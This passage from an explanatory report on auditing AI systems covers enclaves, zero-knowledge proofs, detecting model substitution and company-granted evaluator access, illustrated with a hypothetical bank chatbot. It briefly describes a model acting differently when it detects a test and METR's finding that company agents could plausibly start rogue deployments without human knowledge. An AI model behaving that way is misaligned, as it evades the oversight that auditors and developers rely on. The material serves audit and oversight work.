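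GPUs with enclaves remove most of this overhead. Trask and colleagues cite a figure of less than 5% extra computation from Nvidia, the manufacturer, but did not measure it themselves.

### What the 2026 pilot left to trust

On August 27, 2026, Google announced the first test of this kind in which both sides had confidential material to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model. AVERI, a nonprofit institute that works on AI auditing, used prompts from the benchmark organization MLCommons that no model had ever processed. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind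 evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

These accounts come from the organizations that took part. The technical report gives no test scores, but it openly describes gaps in what outsiders could verify. Gemini depends on proprietary code that would have been too hard to replace for the pilot, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of it or check it against an approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system from its source code and get the same hashes, because the build uses private signing keys.

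The most serious gap is that Google's services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer collude against them, and in this pilot the cloud provider also owned the model under test. The pilot therefore gave good protection against accidents, such as an engineer adding test prompts to training data, but weaker protection against deliberate cheating by Google. An auditor worried about such cheating should ask to use a different company's cloud.

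Physical access matters for the same reason. SecurityWeek reports that researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves by placing a device between the processor and its memory, and that the stolen keys could also undermine Nvidia's GPU protection. Whoever runs the data centre is best placed to attempt such an attack. The pilot used Intel and Nvidia hardware.

Attackers can exploit software flaws without such a device. An attestation identifies the running software but does not guarantee that it is free of vulnerabilities or backdoors, as *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed an enclave system that WhatsApp built for private AI features and found 28 problems, eight of them severe. In one, described in Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private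 Inference* (2026), the system loaded configuration files after the hardware had computed its hashes. A malicious insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used those files to add code without changing the attestation.

Model size is another limit. The pilot ran on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. A model with a trillion parameters in a 16-bit format takes up 2 TB, so its weights alone would fill 25 such GPUs. Linking many enclaves is possible in principle, but the timing of messages between GPUs could leak details of the model, according to the paper on the 2024 trial.

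An enclave also stops the company from watching what the auditor does, which is a drawback when the auditor is testing a version without safeguards. The company can limit the risk by approving only code that runs a fixed number of prompts and has no internet access. This approval step gives each side a veto, as in remote execution. The side that hosts the enclave can also end a test that is going badly by switching off the enclave.

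Both pilots used enclaves only to send prompts and collect answers. In principle, the approved code could also run probes on the model's activations and return a single score. This would give the auditor the benefit of white-box access while the weights, activations and test stayed hidden.

### Proving an answer without revealing the data

With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor doesn't have to trust the company, a cloud provider or a chip manufacturer to report the right answer. The company computes the answer on its own machines and attaches a proof, a piece of data that anyone can check. If the answer were false, the company would have practically no chance of producing a proof that passes. The proof reveals nothing about the secret inputs beyond what the answer reveals.

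*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a system that covers both training and data. The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment to every training example, which fixes the data without revealing it. It then trains the model, proves that each new set of weights follows from the previous one and the committed data, and publishes a commitment to the final weights. An auditor can later send any function of the data and weights, and the company returns the result with a proof that it ran that function on the committed data and weights.

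The function could answer the question about account numbers by comparing each training example with a list of the bank's accounts. The team tested a similar comparison for copyright, proving whether any of 1,020 flower photographs resembled a rights holder's picture. The test cost $108, or about ten cents per photograph.

The table gives the costs of this and other proofs. The last two rows come from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which also reports the VGG-11 figure from an earlier paper. The rest come from Waiwitlikhit and colleagues.

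| What the company proves | Model or data | Cost of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| How highly a recommender ranks an item, to within 5% | Small film recommender | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1% | Small film recommender | $10.59 |
| Whether any training image resembles a protected one | 1,020 photographs | $108 |
| How a change to the inputs would alter recommendations, by training twice | Small film recommender | $8,456 |
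| One training step on one image | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million parameters | 328 seconds |
| One training step | VGG-11, 10 million parameters | 882 seconds |
| A score on a text of 512 tokens | Language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds |
| The same | Language model with 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |

Checking a proof is much cheaper than making one. The MobileNet proof took 10 milliseconds to verify and was only 9 kB long.

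Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that $8,456 is less than 0.1% of the average cost of a financial audit at a large American company. But the recommender learned from only 6,040 users and 3,706 films, and at ten cents per item, checking a billion training documents would cost $100 million. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer because it runs for a long time, each step depends on the one before, and it often involves chance. At 882 seconds a step, proving a million steps one after another would take 28 years, even for a model thousands of times smaller than BankGPT's is likely to be.

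Liang and colleagues avoid this cost by proving nothing about the training. The company commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses the test texts, and the company proves what score the committed model gets on them. Because the weights are fixed before the texts are chosen, the company cannot adapt them to the test. The score could measure how well the model predicts a text, or the difference between its results for two groups.

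The times in the table are sums of separate measurements of the model's main operations, so a complete proof may take longer. At 131 seconds each, 3,000 texts would take one GPU four and a half days, which would be acceptable for an important audit. But the company sees the test texts, so the auditor can use them only once. The proof applies to a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, which may behave slightly differently from the original. A good score also doesn't show what the company trained the model on.

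ZkAudit addresses that question, but the reliability of its answer depends on the function the auditor chose. A function that looks for account numbers as unbroken strings of digits will miss those with spaces, and the auditor cannot browse the data to notice the omission. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against poisoned data, meaning training examples that someone planted to manipulate the model.

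### Choosing a method

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs probably had to become more efficient and less burdensome before companies could rely on them at scale. The Google pilot has since shown that an enclave can protect a real commercial model, but Trask and colleagues still name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Building the tools is also expensive. Good Ventures lists a two-year, $10.9 million grant for OpenMined's work on PySyft and enclaves for evaluating leading models. NIST is also working with OpenMined and plans to use what it learns to develop voluntary standards.

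| Method | What it protects | Cost | Flexibility | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API to hosted internals | The weights, if the company limits what leaves the server | Building the interface; a short delay per experiment | High for experiments on the model | Works for open models; NDIF has no closed ones |
| Remote execution | Data and weights, but not the auditor's questions | Staff time to review each script | Almost any question the company approves | Working software that needs a willing company |
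| Differential privacy | Individual users | Less precise answers, or several times as much data | A few counts or averages over large groups | Well-understood mathematics; needs expert setup |
| Secure enclave | The weights from the auditor and the tests from the company | Little extra computing on a GPU; a lot of legal and review work | Any code both sides approve, if the model fits | First pilots with real secrets |
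| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights and training data, but not the auditor's questions | Minutes of computing per short text; out of reach for training a large model | Checks that the auditor can define exactly in advance | Research prototypes |

The bank could set up remote execution for its logs now, with noise added to the results, because this needs no special hardware or help from the model's provider. The probe for gender would require the provider to build an interface like NDIF's. An enclave would add little to the bank's fairness test, since an auditor can easily write new questions about mortgages. Enclaves make more sense for tests that are hard to replace or dangerous to leak, such as a government's questions about biological weapons. For the account numbers, a script that searches the training data on the provider's servers would take far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof,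 as long as the auditor trusts the provider to run it honestly.

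## Checking that the audited system is the one the public uses

BankGPT's auditor queries a special endpoint, while customers use the app. If the two behave differently, even a careful audit won't accurately describe the system customers use. Volkswagen exploited this kind of gap until regulators exposed it in 2015. Software in its diesel cars detected when an official emissions test was running and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test.

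The audited system can also come to differ from the public one by accident. An engineer might update the app's system prompt and forget to update the audit endpoint, or a new router might send app users, but not the auditor, to a smaller model. In spring 2026, faults in Anthropic's programming tool accidentally created such a difference, affecting the product but not the API.

### Why more queries to the audit endpoint don't help

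A platform can easily deceive an auditor who has only one source of answers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor with a single audit API cannot detect any manipulation that satisfies the fairness threshold. The platform sees the auditor's questions, and the proof assumes that it also knows which measure the auditor will calculate. It can therefore check whether its real answers meet the threshold and, if they don't, return the answers of another model that does.

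Suppose BankGPT recommends the riskiest mortgage to 30% of men and 40% of women, a gap of ten points when only five are permitted. On the audit endpoint, the bank could change enough answers to lower the women's rate to 34%. It could also keep the changed answers consistent, so that rephrased questions would not expose them. The auditor would correctly conclude that the endpoint complies, and sending it a million more queries would make that measurement more precise without revealing the larger gap in the public system.

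What the auditor needs is a second source of answers that the company has not adapted to the audit.

### Asking through ordinary accounts

The easiest second source to get is an ordinary account. The auditor opens several, asks the app and the audit endpoint the same questions, and compares the answers. For this comparison, the endpoint has to run with the app's settings, with the filters blocking and the day's mortgage rates loaded. The auditor can work out what to adjust from the documented differences between the endpoint and the app.

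For the fairness claim, the auditor can compare the outcome directly. Suppose the auditor sends 1,000 questions to the endpoint and 1,000 to the app, and the assistant recommends the riskiest mortgage in 31% of answers on the endpoint and 37% in the app. The standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points, so the six-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The endpoint's results therefore don't carry over to the app, though the auditor doesn't yet know whether the model, the prompt or a filter caused the difference.

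A dishonest company could try to recognise an auditor's questions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists detecting and evading benchmark queries among a provider's possible countermeasures. If a question arrives at the audit endpoint on Monday and in the app on Tuesday, simple software can match the text and repeat Monday's answer. The auditor should use the app first, or randomly send half the questions to the app and half to the endpoint. The app accounts should not use the auditor's name or payment card, and the bank has to agree to such accounts in advance without learning which they are.

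### Testing whether two sets of answers differ

The auditor may also want to know whether the audited and public systems differ in ways the audit did not measure. Comparing their answers one by one doesn't work, because the same system can give different answers to the same question even at temperature 0, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out.

Statistical tests compare whole sets of answers instead. Most research on them concerns model substitution, in which a provider secretly serves a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a function k that scores how similar two answers are. If x and x′ are answers from the audit endpoint, and y and y′ are answers from the app,

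MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If answers resemble each other as much across the two sets as within each set, the result is zero.

The calculation is easiest to follow with tool choices, which *AgentProv* (2026) compares in place of text. Here k is 1 when two answers to the same question use the same tool and 0 otherwise. Suppose that for one mortgage question, the assistant behaves like this:

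| First action | Audit endpoint | App |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the catalogue of rates | 60% | 45% |
| Uses the affordability calculator | 30% | 35% |
| Answers directly | 10% | 20% |

Two endpoint answers match 46% of the time, two app answers match 36.5% of the time, and an endpoint answer matches an app answer 39.5% of the time. MMD² is 0.46 + 0.365 − 2 × 0.395 = 0.035. To test whether chance could explain this value, the auditor shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates MMD², repeating this 1,000 times. If 0.035 exceeds at least 950 of the shuffled values, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

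Long answers need a different k, because two of them are almost never identical. *DiFR* (2025) describes the k in *Model Equality Testing* as comparing two answers position by position and counting the characters or tokens that differ. Suppose one system answers "Yes, safe" half the time and "No, risky" the other half, while another splits its answers evenly between "Yes, risky" and "No, safe". Each word appears equally often in each position for both systems, so the test can't distinguish them, even though they give opposite advice.

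Tests can also miss differences when they have too little data, or flag harmless ones. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured both problems for an audit method called IRIS, with 80 samples per audit. In every row of this table, the changed system answered every query.

| What changed | Audits that flagged it | Average estimate of the share from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, slightly | 8% | 4% |
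| Temperature, raised to 1.5 or 2.0 | 30% | 11% |
| Temperature, lowered to 0 | 60% | 30% |
| Reasoning effort | 61% | 14% |
| The model itself | 78% | 53% |

The method missed more than a fifth of complete substitutions, and its average estimate of the other model's share was about half when the true share was 100%. It also flagged most changes in reasoning effort, which the paper treats as honest adjustments. Those flags are useful in an audit, because a provider might also lower reasoning effort to save money unnoticed. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists this among the realistic ways to do so, along with compressed weights, shortened context and cached answers to earlier requests.

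Partial substitution is much harder to detect. If the app sends a share ρ of its questions to another model, the distance between the two sets of answers is multiplied by ρ, and the number of samples needed grows roughly with 1/ρ². If detecting a complete swap takes 80 answers, detecting a 10% swap takes about 8,000, and a 1% swap about 800,000. *API-TAIL* (2026) calls small shares the hard and economically relevant case, because the provider saves money while leaving most replies unchanged.

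Auditors can run better tests if they have the model's weights or an interface through which the provider scores texts for them. *API-TAIL* calculates, token by token, how likely the advertised model was to write each returned text. The rank-based uniformity test, which *DiFR* also describes, ranks one answer from the suspect API against typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model. If both come from the same model, the suspect answer is equally likely to have any rank. If the API's answers repeatedly rank near the bottom, something in the system behind it has changed.

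These methods must still allow for legitimate differences in temperature, system prompt or serving software. *API-TAIL* warns that comparing an endpoint with a single reference set-up confuses these differences with model substitution. Customers of a hosted model have even less information, so *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) relies entirely on the summaries of a model's reasoning that the service displays.

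An auditor on the provider's premises can also test individual answers by replaying a customer's question on the archived snapshot with the logged seed and checking whether nearly all the tokens match the original answer.

### Hardware that attests to what is running

Besides protecting private tests, secure enclaves can identify the system that serves customers. An enclave's attestation can include hashes of the weights, the filters and the system prompt, along with a key the enclave creates. If the enclave signs every reply with that key, the auditor can check that replies from the app and from the audit endpoint came from machines with identical hashes. Without signed replies, the auditor can't tell from the attestation whether a gateway is sending some customers to a different machine.

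The extra computing is modest, but the company has to run its production servers this way, not just one test machine. Some companies have taken steps toward this. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Google's Private AI Compute gives a server its credentials only after the server's attestation matches "internal reference values". In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a scheme that relies on a TPM, a chip that records hashes of the software a machine loads.

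Google's check protects Google against a tampered server. To use it, an outside auditor would need the reference values and a way to find out which software they represent. Song adds that attestation makes the scheme depend on particular processors.

### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof can show which model produced a reply without requiring trust in hardware. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic and outside cryptographers released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that generates such proofs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as protection against routing services that substitute a cheaper model and attackers who tamper with replies. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that outside evaluators could use it to confirm that they tested the model the company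 serves.

It works in three steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to one exact set of weights. For the test model this took about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests.
2. After a reply, a GPU goes through the computation again and produces a proof that the committed weights lead to this output.
3. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment, the input and the reply, on an ordinary processor and without seeing the weights.

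Checking is cheap because it relies on random tests. Suppose a provider claims that C is the product of two large matrices, A and B. Repeating the multiplication would take as long as doing it the first time. A checker can instead pick a random list of numbers, r, and test whether

A(Br) = Cr

Each side of the equation only requires multiplying matrices by a single list of numbers. For matrices thousands of numbers wide, this takes roughly a thousandth of the work of multiplying two full matrices, and a wrong C almost never passes the check. FlashProve's checks are more elaborate because they cover a whole model and work on encoded data that hides the weights. A hash function makes the random choices, so the provider and the auditor don't have to exchange messages.

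The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active per token. The figures below are Anthropic's measurements, reported in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Pogorelec and Razzaq, 2026).

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed on one H100 GPU | About 110 tokens per second for 24 requests together; 17 for a single request |
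| Size of a proof | About 19 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads; 21 on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | 70 to 95 times as much |

The multiple depends on how busy the ordinary system is, and was about 72 across runs and 94 at the heaviest load tested. This is still a large improvement, since *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described zero-knowledge checks of language models in February 2026 as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

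BankGPT could not use FlashProve yet. The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, and five retrieved policy passages of 500 words each exceed that. Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) reports that FlashProve covers only greedy decoding (temperature 0), but BankGPT runs at temperature 1.0.

It also proves the computation of a whole-number version of the model. Song objects that this is not the version that runs in production, and that an honest provider cannot produce a proof when rounding makes the two versions choose different tokens.

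According to Radar Digital, each proof verifies only one output token, calculated from a context of 1,024 tokens. If so, most of the 110 tokens processed per second would be context, and one H100 would verify one output token about every nine seconds. Verifying a 300-token answer one token at a time would take 46 minutes and produce 5.6 GB of proofs.

The software needs checking too. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol is sound. It also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, quotes the company calling the work "intermediate progress".

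Song, an independent researcher, published a possible successor the same month. FlashProve-Next leaves the serving software unchanged, including its random sampling, and records the values passed between steps of the computation. It then proves only a random selection of those steps, allowing for rounding. Proving one response from a 0.6-billion-parameter model took about 450 seconds of GPU time, and a processor checked an 8 MB proof in about 10 milliseconds. Song has not yet shown that the newest version reveals nothing about the weights.

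Because only some steps are checked, a provider that skips just under half of the computation may still pass at the default threshold. Song chose this threshold because common forms of cheating, such as routing a request to a cheaper model, corrupt nearly all of the computation. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the number of checked steps from 315 to 2,073, which multiplies the checking work by about 6.6.

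The audit checks as many as 315 steps because the provider derives the selection from a hash of its own data, and can keep changing the data in private until it gets a lucky selection. If the selection were honestly random, a handful of checks would catch a provider that cheats on half of the steps. The 315 steps consist of three groups of 105. A half-corrupt computation passes the 105 checks in one group with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even 2⁶⁴ attempts would give the provider only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of passing that group.

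### How many answers to check

An auditor doesn't need a proof for every answer. If a share ρ of answers comes from another model and the auditor checks n answers at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − ρ)ⁿ

With ρ = 1% and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, as in the test for missing log records. Comparing whole sets of answers needed hundreds of thousands of samples to detect a 1% swap because it doesn't show where each answer came from.

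The number of checks needed depends on the share the auditor wants to detect, and hardly at all on the size of the service. For a service with 10 million requests a day, proving 300 of them at 95 times the usual GPU time adds less than 0.3% to that day's computing. For the bank, with 10,000 requests a day, the same checks would add between two and three times the day's computing, so it would do better to spread them over a few months.

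The formula assumes that checking a substituted answer always exposes it. A proof of a single token often won't, because different models often produce the same next token. If the substitute model produces the same token as the right one 80% of the time, checking one random token exposes a substituted answer only 20% of the time. The chance of catching a 1% swap with 300 checks then falls to 45%, and the auditor needs about 1,500 checks to restore the original chance. At FlashProve's speed, generating those proofs would take one H100 about four hours, and verifying them would take about seven.

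The sample also has to cover the times when substitution is likely. BankGPT's app sent 4% of October's questions to a smaller model, and 74 random checks would probably include at least one of those. If all 74 took place at night, they would include none, because the app switches only at busy times. The auditor should choose from replies that customers or ordinary accounts have already received, which is possible because FlashProve produces its proofs after the reply. If the bank knew in advance which requests the auditor would check, it could send just those to the right model.

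One failed proof doesn't show that a company cheated. If rounding makes 1% of honest answers impossible to prove, an honest company will fail about three of 300 checks. The auditor therefore needs to know that rate beforehand, from a test on a system whose model both sides have verified.

### What a matching model leaves open

The app and the audit endpoint can treat people differently even if every proof passes. A proof of inference covers only the step from the model's input to its output. An engineer who switches the filter f12 from blocking to report-only changes what customers read, but every proof remains valid. The proofs also remain valid if the catalogue returns last week's mortgage rate. Song says that FlashProve-Next doesn't cover the truth of tool outputs, and that content from other models, including outside filters and summaries of reasoning, would need its own commitments.

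A FlashProve verifier needs the system prompt because it is part of the model's input. Customers cannot see BankGPT's prompt, so they could not check a proof unless the bank revealed it. The bank could show the prompt to the auditor, who could then confirm that the app's answers used the same version as the audit. FlashProve-Next would include the hidden prompt in the published commitment, so anyone could detect a change without reading it. Hardware attestation can cover both the prompt and the filters, so it is the broader check, but the auditor has to trust the chip.

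None of these identity checks can catch a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, because the same model can serve both auditors and the public. Auditors can still reveal the difference through ordinary accounts, provided that the questions they send there look more like a customer's than those they send to the audit endpoint.

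## What companies have agreed to expose so far

BankGPT's provider probably has no legal duty to give the bank's auditor raw reasoning, activations or a search of its training data, so the bank has to negotiate for them. The access other companies have agreed to give suggests what the bank can realistically ask for. In each case, it helps to know what the company opened, what it withheld and why, who controlled publication, and what the auditor could conclude.

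### Hiring software

Some of the earliest cases come from companies that sell software for screening job applicants. One of them, pymetrics, had applicants play short computer games and recommended the ones whose results resembled those of a client's successful employees. It tested its models against the four-fifths rule, a guideline used by US employment regulators. Under the rule, a tool that recommends 50% of the men who apply should recommend at least 40% of the women.

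*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes an audit of pymetrics's hiring software by researchers from Northeastern University. pymetrics let the researchers examine its source code, which the public never saw. They concluded that the software applied the fairness test that the company described. They did not examine whether the games identify good employees, which matters just as much to a rejected applicant. pymetrics funded the audit, and several of its staff are co-authors of the paper. The paper discloses both facts, which give readers some reason for caution, but it answers a narrow question clearly.

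HireVue, which sells software for scoring recorded job interviews, kept more control over what the public learned. It hired ORCAA, the auditing firm of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to examine one use of its product, ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. In January 2021, HireVue presented the results as favorable to its assessments in general. It offered the report only to readers who accepted limits on how they could use it.

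Alex Engler, a policy researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the report and argued in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021) that the audit did not support the conclusion that all of HireVue's assessments were unbiased. The audit did not cover HireVue's analysis of applicants' faces, which critics had objected to most and which the company said it had stopped. ORCAA's work may have been sound, but most people saw HireVue's summary of it.

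New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a summary of each year's bias audit of their hiring tools, and the city has enforced this rule since July 2023. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these summaries and found them on 18, fewer than 5%.

The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does so. The missing summaries therefore don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because an outsider can't tell an employer that ignores it from one that uses no such tool.

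Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors, for *Auditing Work*. New York City required companies to have an audit but gave auditors no right to the evidence, and auditors described great difficulty in getting data from employers and from the vendors that build the tools. Most companies considered their tools exempt, and interviewees disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Even an auditor who got the data could conclude little, because the law requires selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity but sets no limit that a tool must meet.

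### METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic

No law required the leading AI developers to accept the audits described below. METR, the nonprofit that tested GPT-5, conducted many of them, and several concern Anthropic. The terms have varied between audits.

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic showed METR the unredacted report, a critique by one of its own safety teams, and sample data from alignment tests. Anthropic staff also answered METR's questions in writing and in interviews.

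Anthropic made fairly small redactions in the public version. They covered how it filters training data, how it trains models, how its models differ from one another, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic said it made them because of the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity. METR had both versions, so it could confirm that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred. It also found the stated reasons fair on balance.

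Only two redactions mattered to METR's conclusions, both about how much more capable the newer models were than their predecessors. METR recommended that the public report describe the kind of evidence Anthropic had removed, and Anthropic added that description. METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant problems with Anthropic's report, and the final version listed three, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the original six. METR could publish its own review but not Anthropic's answers to its questionnaire.

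METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) wrote that the evidence was inadequate to establish this. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

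METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the non-public evidence behind its assessment, including some of Anthropic's internal monitoring for faster AI research and five passages missing from the public report. METR also published its original review, so readers can see what it thought of the report before Anthropic planned any changes.

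Anthropic had much more control over METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR then signed off on the final text. METR (2026) discloses this at the top of the page. Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee, and 10 business days of API access with visible reasoning. The access period was half the minimum that the EU's Code of Practice sets for most evaluations. METR called its assessment preliminary. An auditor's publication rights at one company can therefore change within a year, so readers can infer little about a report's independence from the auditor's name.

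### The four-company pilot

METR ran the pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report* with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February 16 to March 16, 2026. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought. It also provided non-public information about the models' abilities, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public facts could appear in the public report, and could have METR remove or anonymise the rest.

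The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement over some earlier arrangements. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

A company could also leave the pilot without public disclosure at any time before it approved the use of its information. A fifth company could have joined, seen an alarming private report and withdrawn, and the public report would still have named four companies. Readers would not have known that the worst result was missing. There is no evidence that this happened.

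METR noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some details supporting its key claims were redacted without a note. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR explains that its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

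METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make those deployments very hard to shut down. It stands by this conclusion despite the limits on the process. The conclusion is useful for judging the industry, but a bank choosing a model provider would learn almost nothing from it about which of the four companies monitored its agents best.

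### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Apollo Research has called for the same kind of access because serious problems can arise long before a model is finished.

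Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a six-member team from METR had started to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the team equipment, workspace and use of its internal tools. Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) points out that the company cannot veto publication. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

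Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show this information to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can.

METR's first major result, published on November 5, shows how little evidence a company can expose. Several METR staff had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, equal to about two and a half people working full time, or about 27 person-weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

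Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for an investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared: measurements from the stages of training, the computing power used in each area, unreleased models' scores, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. Few outsiders have seen such figures for a leading developer.

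METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by disclosing that Anthropic redacted from the public report a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. The report listed which important evidence METR could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

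METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Readers can follow part of the reasoning, because METR published an analysis based on Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many benchmarks:

| Analysis of the index | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
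|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR suggested that the lowest single estimate, 1.4, may reflect earlier Anthropic scores that were too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders can weigh those explanations, but they cannot check whether anything is likely to slow the acceleration soon, because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

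METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, because another careful team might have reached a different number from the same evidence.

### What the private report added

METR's access also showed how a true public statement can leave out an important doubt. Anthropic's public report of August 2026 acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but conceded that the true factor could plausibly be above 2.

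METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but METR thinks these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

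This is a strong argument for giving auditors the private version of a company's report. METR only had to compare two descriptions of the same estimate, not find a hidden experiment or a false number, but no member of the public could have made that comparison.

Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as a necessary tradeoff, though he wished there had been fewer. He also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence. Lawmakers could then see it without revealing it to Anthropic's rivals, provided that Congress kept it confidential.

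### OpenAI's pilots

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that analyses the internal workings of models.

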